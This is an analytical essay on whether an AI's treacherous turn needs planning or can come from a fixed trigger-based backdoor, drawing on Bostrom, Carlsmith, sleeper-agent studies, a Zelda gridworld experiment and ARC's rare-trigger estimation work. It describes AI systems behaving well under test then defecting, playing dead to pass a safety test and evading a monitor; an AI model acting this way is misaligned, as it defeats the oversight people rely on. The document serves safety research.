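# Treacherous turns from fixed conditional policies rather than planning

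## What a treacherous turn is, and how a fixed policy differs from a plan

A treacherous turn happens when an AI system switches from cooperative to harmful behaviour once it is strong enough that people cannot stop it, or once they have stopped testing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 to explain why developers might learn very little about an advanced system from good test results. He pictured a system that understands its situation and waits for an opportunity to act. A much simpler mechanism could produce the same sequence of events without foresight or patience: a fixed rule under which the system causes harm when some condition holds and behaves well otherwise. Whether this deserves the same name and the same worry depends on which features of a treacherous turn one considers essential.

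### Bostrom's account

In a treacherous turn, as Bostrom (2014) defines it in *Superintelligence*, an AI "behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)" while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to remake the world according to its own values. Bostrom introduces the definition with a story. Over some decades, AI systems come to run trains, cars and military vehicles, and accidents fall as the systems get smarter, so the public concludes that smarter means safer. A research group then builds a machine that approaches general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The machine behaves more reassuringly as it gets smarter, so the group lets it out, and catastrophe follows. The trend that reassured the researchers was real, but it reversed at a point beyond all of their data.

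In Bostrom's account, the system reasons that if its goals conflict with those of its makers, showing this early would be a mistake, because they could still switch it off or change it. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum page, describes a threshold of power below which an agent does better by trading and cooperating than by fighting. Above it, the agent can take by force what it previously had to bargain for, and can resist anyone who tries to shut it down or alter its goals. The agent's goals stay the same throughout, but the best way to reach them changes.

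Bostrom's critics could reply that developers should test a system for benevolence in a closed environment and release it only if it passes. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, examines how the treacherous turn blocks this reply. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom treats advanced AI systems as strategic actors that anticipate human responses and plan around them, much as a man might feign boredom with a colleague's research so that the colleague tells him everything and he can steal it. Friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well during the test, so developers cannot tell from good behaviour which kind they have. Danaher compares this to the argument of some theists that people cannot infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it looks pointless, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding.

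Bostrom warned against reading his model too narrowly. A system might be indifferent to its own survival because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might then break down on purpose, in a way that looks instructive, so that they trust the successor more. A system might also turn without a long pretence beforehand. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For years it does good work because it has no other way to achieve this. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better, and if nobody can stop it by then, it acts at once.

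That last case makes deceit less central to the turn than other definitions do. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, an entry in the wiki of a forum where much of this debate took place, defines the event as one in which a system "has been pretending to be aligned" because it was weak. Bostrom's variations involve a wider range of motives, but in all of them the system works out the consequences of possible actions and picks the one with the best results.

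### Policies, plans and triggers

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, a *policy* is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden faults in AI models, defines the term this way, with a neural network's weights determining the mapping. Two systems that do the same thing in response to every possible observation have the same policy, even if their internal mechanisms differ. The term therefore lets us describe behaviour without specifying the mechanism, so we can ask whether the mechanism matters.

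Planning is one way of computing a policy. A planning system predicts, at the time of acting, what several available actions would lead to, compares the results and takes the action that comes out best. Write x for everything the system observes, f(x, a) for the result it predicts from action a, and V for the score it gives to a result. Then:

π_plan(x) = the action a for which V(f(x, a)) is highest

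A fixed conditional policy needs neither f nor V. It needs a test T, which returns 0 or 1, and two ways of behaving:

π(x) = π_good(x) if T(x) = 0

π(x) = π_bad(x) if T(x) = 1

The trigger is the condition that T checks for, and the payload is what the system does when the trigger is present. Security researchers call the pair a backdoor or a trojan when someone has deliberately put it into a model and left the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Reese and colleagues describe trojans as dormant in normal testing until the trigger appears. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a certain patch on it. The patch is the trigger, and failing to detect that zebra is the payload. A payload need not be a fixed output. When triggered, one of the programme's language models answered the user's question correctly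 and then added an advertisement for a fictional product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its training data.

The two-line formula is common in this field. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for game-playing agents, uses it with one policy that plays to win and another that makes the agent lose when the trigger appears. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) adds that one can count "trigger active" as part of the present state, even when the trigger is a whole sequence of moves by an opponent, so that the policy does not depend explicitly on history. Bostrom's schemer, by contrast, goes through a period of deliberate concealment. A fixed conditional policy has no pretence to keep up during testing, because it simply assigns an output to each input, and the inputs that lead to harm have not come up yet.

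*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adapts the formula to language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email and file storage. In this version, T can depend on the conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model, so the rule need not be in the model's weights. Matsuoka says a treacherous turn needs only a condition that stays hidden in ordinary service, a later observation that switches the behaviour, and enough authority to act on it, so the model need not have intent, loyalty or consciousness.

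However, the formula also fits planners. If T(x) = 1 in exactly those situations where the calculations of Bostrom's schemer favour striking, the formula describes the schemer perfectly. So the word "fixed" has to describe how the system arrives at its behaviour. A system with a fixed conditional policy checks whether the condition holds and then acts, without weighing whether acting would be worthwhile.

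### A guard robot and an unlocked door

Suppose a robot guards a warehouse with a vault full of gold. It follows every order from the staff as long as the vault door is locked. The first time someone leaves the door unlocked, the robot goes in, takes the gold and drives away.

Two different machines could behave like this. The lookup robot follows a two-line rule: if the door is locked, obey; if the door is unlocked, enter, load the gold and leave by the main gate. The planning robot scores outcomes by how much gold it ends up holding. While the door is locked, it predicts that disobeying would get it switched off with no gold and that obeying will keep it near the vault, so it obeys. When the door is unlocked, it predicts that a theft would succeed, so it steals the gold.

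The owners try ten thousand orders, always with the door locked, and both robots obey every time. The robots also behave identically on the day of the theft, so an investigator who watched it happen still could not tell which one the owners had bought. The investigator could distinguish them by testing inputs where the trigger is present but theft brings no advantage, or where theft would bring an advantage but the trigger is absent.

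| Situation | Lookup robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked, vault visibly empty | Goes in | Stays on patrol |
| Door unlocked, engineer nearby with an off switch | Goes in | Stays on patrol until the engineer leaves |
| Door locked, large hole in the vault wall, nobody about | Stays on patrol | Goes in through the hole |
| Door unlocked, main gate blocked | Takes the gold and stops at the gate | Takes the gold and finds another way out |

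The empty vault, the engineer and the hole in the wall each separate the trigger from the advantage. The first two present only the trigger, and the third presents only the advantage. The blocked gate tests the behavior that the trigger sets off, because a fixed routine fails where a planner would improvise.

These inputs give evidence but not proof. Someone could add lines for empty vaults and engineers to the lookup robot's rule, and for any finite list of situations, some table matches the planner on all of them. But such a table grows quickly, and a person or a training process has to fill it in, so each further match makes a simple rule less plausible. A planning robot can also be mistaken for a lookup rule if it doesn't understand what an off switch is and so walks past the engineer. Mixed designs also exist. A robot might check the door with a fixed rule and then plan the robbery.

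### The stick insect, the opossum and the poker player

Researchers studying animal behaviour faced this problem first. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986.

The lowest level of deception is passive. A stick insect misleads predators without taking any action, and it cannot stop, because its camouflage is part of its body.

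Conditioned deception responds to the surroundings. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. Smith and colleagues put learned habits at the same level. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden; it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. Mitchell and Thompson had separated innate and learned responses, but Smith and colleagues combine them because the distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Among AI systems, they place here a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think such a model is probably not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular.

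In strategic deception, also called complex or tactical deception, an agent deceives because of the effect it expects to have on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a strong hand and fold. If she thought the opponent would call, she would play differently.

That conditional can be used to distinguish these cases. Smith and colleagues propose watching whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, that suggests conditioning. The engineer with the off switch is the same kind of test, and on this scale the lookup robot belongs with the opossum and the planning robot with the poker player.

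Smith and colleagues care mainly about strategic deception, such as the poker player's. They argue that developers already have ways of dealing with much non-strategic deception. For instance, developers can measure flattery by chatbots and reduce it with further training, whereas a strategic deceiver might work to defeat the measurement. This argument is persuasive for flattery, which turns up in ordinary conversation, but less so for a conditioned response whose cue nobody has yet presented, because there is nothing to measure yet.

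Surveys of AI deception tend instead to define it by its effect. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and says this does not require AI systems literally to have beliefs or goals. Its examples include AI agents that learned to play dead and so escaped a safety test designed to eliminate fast-replicating variants. One can apply the definition to those agents without settling whether they foresaw anything.

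Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a similar but more detailed definition in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*. A signal deceives if it induces a belief that does not match the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. They say this definition avoids attributing intention, but it mentions the sender's belief, and the same survey lists planning among the capabilities that deception requires. The definition is also hard to apply to the lookup robot. The robot's good record does lead the owners to a false belief, and they act on it by leaving the robot near the vault, but it is hard to say what benefits a two-line rule, or what it believes. Defining deception by its effects therefore allows reflexes to count as deceptive, but does not quite settle whether the lookup robot deceives anyone.

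These questions were hypothetical for about a decade, until researchers began to build sleeper-style models, which are language models deliberately given a backdoor to study hidden misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues examine the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger phrase is present, and ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or is executing a conditioned reflex.

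There are three views on how models with fixed conditional policies relate to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The first is that betrayal requires planning, because only a system that reasons about its overseers can pick the moment when striking will succeed. The hypothesis of deceptive alignment describes such a system, a model that behaves well in training in order to act differently later. The second view is that a fixed rule is enough, because the harm is the same whether or not the model planned it. The third is that danger depends on how many situations trigger the harmful behaviour and how many different acts can follow, rather than on intention. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises work by Kwon and colleagues that uses these two dimensions to map models that covertly serve a particular person or organisation.

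## The view that betrayal needs planning

People who think a treacherous turn requires planning can accept that a fixed rule sometimes does damage, but they argue that it would rarely do the kind that people can't recover from, which is what made Bostrom's scenario alarming. To do that much damage, a system would have to keep the right people fooled, act at the right moment, get past any obstacles that turn up, and succeed the first time. On this view, a system that compares the consequences of its actions could do all of this, but one that responds to a cue could do it only by luck or because someone else did the planning.

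### Choosing the moment

The right moment for an AI system to turn on people is hard to fix in advance. *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn*, a forum post that proposes a simulated world for testing the idea, points out that a system that turned too early might lose. Even if it won, it would need enough robots and energy sources to keep industry running without people. The right moment therefore depends on how intelligent the system is and how large a challenge it faces. Both can change from month to month, and a system that plans can revise its estimate as they do. A system with a fixed rule acts on its trigger, which may appear when the system has no chance of success.

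*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes a deceptively aligned model as one that acts as its designers intend when it perceives a lot of oversight and pursues its own goals when it perceives little. Apollo thinks this is much more likely to end in catastrophe than ordinary lying, because the model's behaviour is more goal-directed. It gives the example of a politician who lies consistently to win power and overthrow democracy. The politician's lies all serve the same goal, so their effects accumulate. Apollo does not count a pathological liar who tells many people unrelated lies as strategic. It considers deception more strategic the better planned it is, so its position does not require a sharp line between planners and everything else.

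The view is also hard to test because a planner can choose when to betray. According to the forum post, the system must not be able to tell that its world is simulated, or it might delay its betrayal until it got out. A commenter objects that any AI smart enough for the experiment would have learned about the real world from its training data, so the toy world would not fool it. If that is right, good behaviour in the simulation would be weak evidence of how the system would behave outside it.

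### Carlsmith's conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the kind of planning a dangerous system would need. He gives three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways nobody intended. They concern the system's agency, motivations and incentives.

This view sets four conditions on a system's agency. The system must be able to search over plans and choose between them by some criteria. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning. It must later carry out the plan rather than drop it for another. And its search must include plans that involve going rogue.

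The second of these rules out a fixed conditional policy, even in a system that can plan. Carlsmith's example is a language model that can write a decent business plan but does not choose its words by predicting and comparing their effects. He adds that people, too, often act without planning.

The motivation conditions are that the system cares at least a little about what happens in the world and cares over a long enough period. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers but may not have time to.

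Carlsmith spends most of his effort on incentives. He imagines an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (the pay-out), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved (the path), how bad it would be to get caught (failure), and how happy she is in her job (satisfaction). With p for her chance of success, a rough version of the comparison is that she steals if:

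p × (pay-out − path) − (1 − p) × failure > satisfaction

Suppose she puts the pay-out at 100, the path at 20, failure at 90 and satisfaction at 30. With p = 0.5, the left side is −5, so she stays honest. If a flaw in the payment system raises p to 0.95, the left side rises to 71.5 and she steals the money. Her motives are the same in both cases. Carlsmith assumes only that an AI would give more weight to more likely outcomes, not that it would do this arithmetic exactly.

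In Bostrom's scenario, the extreme case, the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it is far enough ahead of everyone else to achieve complete world domination. If takeover is also easy by many routes, p is close to 1 and it hardly matters how bad failure would be. The system can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Its choice then depends on whether it prefers having taken over to carrying on as before, and Carlsmith thinks even a weak preference could be enough.

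The planning view gives a reason to expect betrayal from systems that nobody designed to betray. Many different goals are easier to achieve with more power, so planners with very different goals could all end up seeking it. Carlsmith says that if power-seeking did not make sense from the AI's own perspective, it would be much less clear why many different systems should converge on it. Each harmful fixed rule, by contrast, needs its own explanation, such as a saboteur or an accident of training.

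But Carlsmith limits his claim to what he calls the "most paradigmatic" rogue behaviour. He sets aside systems that come to value power for its own sake because training rewarded it, and he accepts that AIs, like people, can behave irrationally. His earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is stricter, and lists planning among the things an AI needs to be a system that might seek takeover successfully. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also assumes agentic planning, among other properties. The stricter claim is partly true by definition, because "takeover-seeking" describes behaviour aimed at a goal, which a system without goals cannot do. The definition doesn't settle how much harm such a system could do in other ways.

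The difference matters for Carlsmith's recommendations. He expects companies to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, since a good AI employee has to plan, and he thinks existing agents already meet several of them in weak form. He also suggests that systems that are not agents, or that care only about the near term, could help keep the planners in check. For example, he says that looking for backdoors in code does not seem to need much long-range optimisation. This division of labour makes sense if planned betrayal is the only danger. But if a fixed rule can be just as harmful, the non-planning checker could also be dangerous, because it might have such a rule.

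### Link and the shopkeeper

The best-known attempt to produce a treacherous turn in a working program is a small video game. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in a 2016 blog post, using characters from *The Legend of Zelda*, and Michaël Trazzi built a version in 2018. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues describe Trazzi's game and test whether its result holds up.

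The game takes place on a grid of six squares by four. The learning agent, Link, earns hearts by collecting rupees, a kind of coin, and putting them in a pot for a shopkeeper. Link would do better to use the heart-making machine directly, but if he tries this while the shopkeeper is alive, he loses the equivalent of 100 hearts. For the first 100 steps of each round, a shot from Link's bow kills the shopkeeper only half the time, and he loses about 10 hearts if he misses. For the remaining 100 steps, he has a "bow of light", which never misses. Trazzi's trained agent collected rupees until the new bow arrived, then killed the shopkeeper and took hearts from the machine.

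This looks like a treacherous turn from the outside, but Link needed about 2,000 rounds to learn it. A commenter on the forum where Trazzi presented the game objected that in a real treacherous turn, the agent understands its environment well enough to predict that betrayal will benefit it before it does anything openly hostile. Link had learned this by trial and error. Trazzi himself had written that the agent did not model its supervisor or conceal its intentions.

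Another participant in the discussion defended the demonstration by suggesting that readers imagine the first 1,999 rounds taking place in Link's mind, with only the last one real. That would require planning, which the game left out. The agent would need an accurate model of the shopkeeper and would choose its action by comparing predicted results.

The need for practice also affects how much warning people get. During training, Link shot at shopkeepers in full view, so anyone watching the early rounds would have known what he was learning. The same commenter thought the game fitted a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it becomes good enough at deception to hide them. A planner could skip the practice, so its first visible attempt might succeed.

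Ashcraft and colleagues found that Link, Trazzi's agent, had learned even less than critics assumed. Trazzi used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Because the layout never varied, Link could succeed by memorising one exact sequence of moves. It failed completely when the starting position changed.

They then tried to get the behaviour from neural networks. They randomised the positions of Link and the objects, and adjusted the rewards so that betrayal would earn more than honest work once Link had the better bow. No treacherous turn appeared, because once an agent had learned to collect rupees, it stopped exploring and never discovered the option with the higher reward. They also failed with a second game, in which a shortcut across a forbidden square increases the reward only when the supervisor is away. The final report on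 the wider research programme, by Reese and colleagues, confirms that no treacherous turn arose naturally in the environments the team explored.

These failures fit the idea that repetition is a poor way to learn betrayal, since an agent that earns high reward from an honest habit can stop searching for anything better. But they are weak evidence for it, because Ashcraft and colleagues suggest several ordinary technical causes, including important events that happened too rarely for the networks to learn from them. The experiments also did not test the other half of the planning view, because none of the agents was a planner with a model of its supervisor.

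### A deceptive policy and the concept of deception

In another forum exchange, about systems that learn through repeated feedback to mislead people, a participant argued that such learning would not lead to a treacherous turn. He wrote that such an agent learns "a deceptive policy", whereas a treacherous turn would typically require "the concept of deception".

A child who has learned only that saying "I've brushed my teeth" gets her a bedtime story will say it even when her father is holding her dry toothbrush. An older child knows that her father's beliefs depend on what he has seen, and that a false one can be useful to her, so she wets the toothbrush first. She may never have done this before, and nobody had to reward her for it. She has a concept that she can apply to new situations and people, whereas the younger child has a policy that works in the situations where she learned it.

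Forum users similarly objected to calling it a treacherous turn when simulated organisms evolved to play dead during a test. One wrote that he would expect a treacherous turn to involve "a degree of planning and human-modelling", and that behaving differently in different environments without planning to did not amount to a phase of deception. Another replied that failed or primitive examples like this are the warnings people should hope to get from weaker systems, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss them over a definition.

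Both positions can be right, because they differ mainly on what the examples are for. The organisms are weak evidence of how an intelligent schemer would behave, but they show that a test can select for behaviour that passes it.

It is also unclear how much the policy differs from the concept. A child presumably gets from the policy to the concept partly through experience with different people and different lies. In the discussion of Trazzi's game, someone suggested training the agent against many kinds of supervisor until it learned in general that it is better to wait when someone can punish you, but knew of no algorithm that could generalise in this way. If an algorithm could, repetition would have produced the concept, and the objection would apply only to agents with narrow experience.

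### Why Smith and colleagues study only strategic deception

Smith and colleagues argue for concentrating on planners by contrasting them with chatbots that flatter users. They accept that flattery can do serious harm, for example when a chatbot encourages delusions in a vulnerable user. But developers can measure flattery and train it away, because the model keeps flattering people during testing. A strategic deceiver that knows it is being tested might behave better until the test is over, so developers may need a tool that examines the model's internal workings.

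Their second reason is that conditioned deception and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. A detector could therefore score well on examples of one and still miss the other. Researchers who mix the two in one set of examples may not know what their results mean.

This second reason is sound whichever view of the treacherous turn is correct. The argument from measurement does not cover a cue that never comes up in testing, and rare cues are easy to miss. Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction q of the inputs that testers try. The chance that n independent tests include it at least once is:

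1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model flatters one user in ten, 10,000 tests will find about 1,000 cases. If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the same 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it, but it would occur about 100 times in 100 million conversations after release. If the trigger never occurs in testing, as with the guard robot's unlocked door, q is zero and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the behaviour.

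Ashcraft and colleagues give a small example of a treacherous turn that needs no planning. After their agents failed to develop one, they trained the behaviour into three of them, with the bow of light as the cue. Each agent was tested for 100 rounds without the bow and never attacked the shopkeeper. When the agents had the bow from the start, they attacked in 97 to 100 rounds out of 100. None of them had to recognise a test or hide anything to behave well in every round without the bow.

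Simple behaviour may get past even a monitor designed to detect it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned reflex than a plan to conceal bias, given how narrow the training was. If so, training produced behaviour that evaded the monitor without the model needing any information about the monitor.

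Smith and colleagues say they do not want to play down other kinds of deception. Their argument is a reasonable basis for choosing what to research, but it does not show that developers can already deal with every conditioned response.

Someone who thinks betrayal needs planning can still reply that a rare trigger usually won't occur at a good time to attack. The agents that attacked on a cue did so at the right moment because the researchers had chosen the bow of light as the cue, and it was also the weapon that made the attack certain to succeed.

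## The view that a fixed trigger is enough

Even if a rare trigger usually won't occur at a good time to attack, it sometimes might. People who think a fixed rule is enough for a treacherous turn build on that possibility. Their argument has three premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on what it does and when, not on why it does it.
2. A fixed rule can produce the same act on the same occasion as a plan.
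3. A test shows how a system behaves only on the inputs that the test contains.

Conclusion: a system can pass every test and then betray the people who rely on it, without planning anything.

The guard robots fit each step, because the lookup robot stole the same gold as the planning robot, and no test with the door locked revealed that it would steal.

Apollo's comparison of the politician with the pathological liar gives a reason to doubt premise 1. A politician's reason for telling a lie doesn't change the damage the lie does, but knowing the reason helps to predict the next lie. So the premise is more plausible for a single act than for a long campaign. Carlsmith's doubts concern premise 2. He could accept that some rule would match a planner on any given occasion and still ask why a real system would contain that rule. Smith and colleagues don't deny premise 3, but their confidence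 about flattery depends on the premise mattering little in practice, because flattery keeps turning up in tests.

Other critics accept all three premises, and some of the forum users object only to calling the result a treacherous turn. One could also object that the argument describes an ordinary rare fault, the kind engineers deal with all the time. This objection is easier to judge once we know how a trigger can escape testing.

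### A trigger that nobody can produce

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed an extreme example. He imagines a model that behaves badly if it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has yet found.

The rule is easy to follow because checking factors is far easier than finding them. Most people would need a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but could check it in under a minute. In the same way, a model could multiply two numbers in its input and compare the result with RSA-2048.

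Developers often look for bad behaviour through adversarial training. An adversary, which may be a team of people or another model, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers then train the model until it behaves well on them. Against Christiano's model, this search fails even if the adversary fully understands the rule. The adversary knows what a bad input would contain but can't write one without factoring RSA-2048. Guessing is hopeless because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of about the right length. The adversary can't find the factors gradually either, because the model behaves just as well on nearly correct factors as on unrelated text.

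After release, the developers no longer control what the model reads. If someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 ten years later, the model may come across them and start to misbehave. This trigger does no harm if it never occurs, but there are also triggers unrelated to cryptography that developers can't produce in advance, such as next year's news.

A planner could use the same trigger. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests that a deceptive system might pick a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve, and wait for the answer. The search for bad inputs would fail against this system for the same reason.

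One possible remedy is to let the adversary edit the model as well as its inputs. If the model contains a simple check for the factors, the adversary could edit the model to act as though the check had succeeded. This could work against a two-line rule if the adversary can find the rule in the model's weights. But it could also cause false alarms, because a well-behaved model might be able to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and an edit might turn those predictions into the model's own behaviour.

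### Rare triggers and absent triggers

Most triggers would be easier to produce than the factors of RSA-2048, but they could still be rare. As an illustration, suppose that a trigger occurs in one input per 100 million, in tests and in ordinary use alike. The chance that a million tests include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%

If people use the model a billion times a day after release, the trigger will occur about ten times a day. The developers would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures in testing, and would probably see several on the first day after release. They would need about 300 million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the trigger before release.

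The gap between testing and use is often wider than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Some developers now test on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in developing the method, but does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

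Jones and colleagues try to get more information from small tests by looking for near misses. A model may comply with a dangerous request only once in a thousand attempts. They measure the probability that the model complies with each query, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

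This works if risk rises in a regular way from one query to the next. But a sharp trigger might produce no near misses, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so that each kind of input is as common in one as in the other. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real queries may be more likely to cause failures.

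If the inputs in testing are distributed differently from those in use, a trigger can be common in use but never occur in testing. The table below compares rare triggers with one that is absent from testing, assuming that any test containing the trigger would expose the bad behaviour. The last column is for developers who start with a 10 per cent suspicion that their model has the trigger, and gives their suspicion after a million tests without a failure.

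| How often the trigger occurs in tests | Chance that a million tests include it | Chance that a billion tests include it | Suspicion after a million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | 63% | Almost 100% | 3.9% |
| Once in 100 million | 1% | Over 99.99% | 9.9% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Developers can deal with a trigger that is rare in their tests by running more of them. If the trigger never appears in those tests, even a billion clean results give developers no reason to be less suspicious, and they need different tests.

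OpenAI's replayed conversations make tests more like real use. Its model GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of simulated traffic as looking like a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and almost all of the material in traditional test sets. Replay should therefore help with any trigger that amounts to "this doesn't look like a test". It helps less with triggers that depend on something new, since the conversations come from the past. OpenAI warns that old traffic may be a poor guide after a world event or the release of a new tool.

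### Estimating the risk without finding the input

Christiano's own answer to the RSA-2048 problem was to have the adversary search for descriptions of inputs, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls "pseudo-inputs". An adversary that can't factor RSA-2048 can still write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the developers could then penalise the model if it would misbehave on any input that fits the description.

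*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions for relaxed adversarial training to work. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on those. The hard part is working out how a model would respond to a description without an example to run.

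ARC has turned this into a problem of estimating probabilities. In ARC's illustration, an AI engineering assistant suggests actions, and a second program, a catastrophe detector, judges whether each action would cause large-scale harm. The aim is to estimate how often the detector would go off across a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody has found. Suppose the detector goes off only when 20 internal features of the assistant are active together, and each is active one time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability that small, but someone who understood the network's structure could calculate it.

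This avoids premise 3, since it doesn't depend on a test that contains the trigger. ARC also argues that rough estimates could be enough to expose a deceptive model. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for the real world and act too soon, so its probability of catastrophe would be tiny but still well above that of a benign model.

That argument applies better to a planner than to a fixed rule, because a planner has to judge whether it is being tested and can judge wrongly. Christiano's model only has to multiply, so it would make no revealing mistakes on inputs without the factors. ARC accepts that its method would miss some cases in which the AI system has information about a coming opportunity and the testers do not. It hopes to solve this by including in the estimate any information the system has about its future inputs. But a system with a fixed rule may have no information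 about when its trigger will arrive, so there may be nothing to include. ARC also hopes, more broadly, to use information from the training process, which would be more helpful here.

The experiments are still a long way from this goal. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how often a model would produce one particular token, a word or piece of a word. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that methods that search through inputs often fail to find any that produce the rarest outputs, so they estimate the probability as zero.

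Their alternative searches through the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target output, makes small changes to them, and repeats this until some produce it. This avoided many of the false zeros, but they tried it only on small models with one, two or four layers. But some combinations of activations may not correspond to any possible input, so an alarming estimate might describe a situation that could never arise.

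Other researchers have applied rare-event methods to large commercial models, but to simpler behaviour. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten passes a certain length, and one in ten of those passes a greater length, then one answer in 100 passes the greater length. Two more such steps would reach one in 10,000.

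The search can make gradual progress on length, but a rule that is either on or off may offer no intermediate progress to follow. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply only to the prompts they constructed and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. So their method addresses rarity but not the problem of absent triggers.

ARC is now trying to avoid sampling altogether. In *ARC progress update*, ARC researcher Eric says that in 2025 the group focused on finding methods that outperform random sampling for understanding what neural networks output. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this for a simple type of network by estimating its behaviour directly from the weights. It suggests that similar estimates for the most advanced models could catch deceptive alignment during training. ARC then plans to train a model until its estimated rate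 of catastrophe is acceptably small. But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, let alone a hidden rule, so this result is little evidence of how well the plan would work on a trained model.

### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out the closest parallel between the schemer and the fixed rule. ARC uses the term "defection triggers" for inputs with clues that training is over, which would make a deceptively aligned model stop behaving well. It matches the terms as follows:

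| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well outside training | Original model, before anyone tampered with it |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

In both columns, the first two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs and very differently on the trigger. This is why ARC can treat deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. The comparison supports premise 3 in particular, because testers would face this problem whether or not the model reasons.

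A model with a backdoor isn't necessarily a schemer. ARC's definition of deceptive alignment includes the model's reasoning about its training, and the table leaves that reasoning out.

The main difference ARC names is that a deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training rather than from an adversary. To make the comparison work, ARC treats the training process as an adversary. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about ARC's research, calls this "a worst case assumption about the training process".

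ARC is cautious about how far this assumption applies. An adversary with no restrictions would always win, but any particular restriction might be unrealistic. ARC's theorems about when a defender can detect a backdoor assume a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a schemer's trigger would depend on the schemer's careful reasoning.

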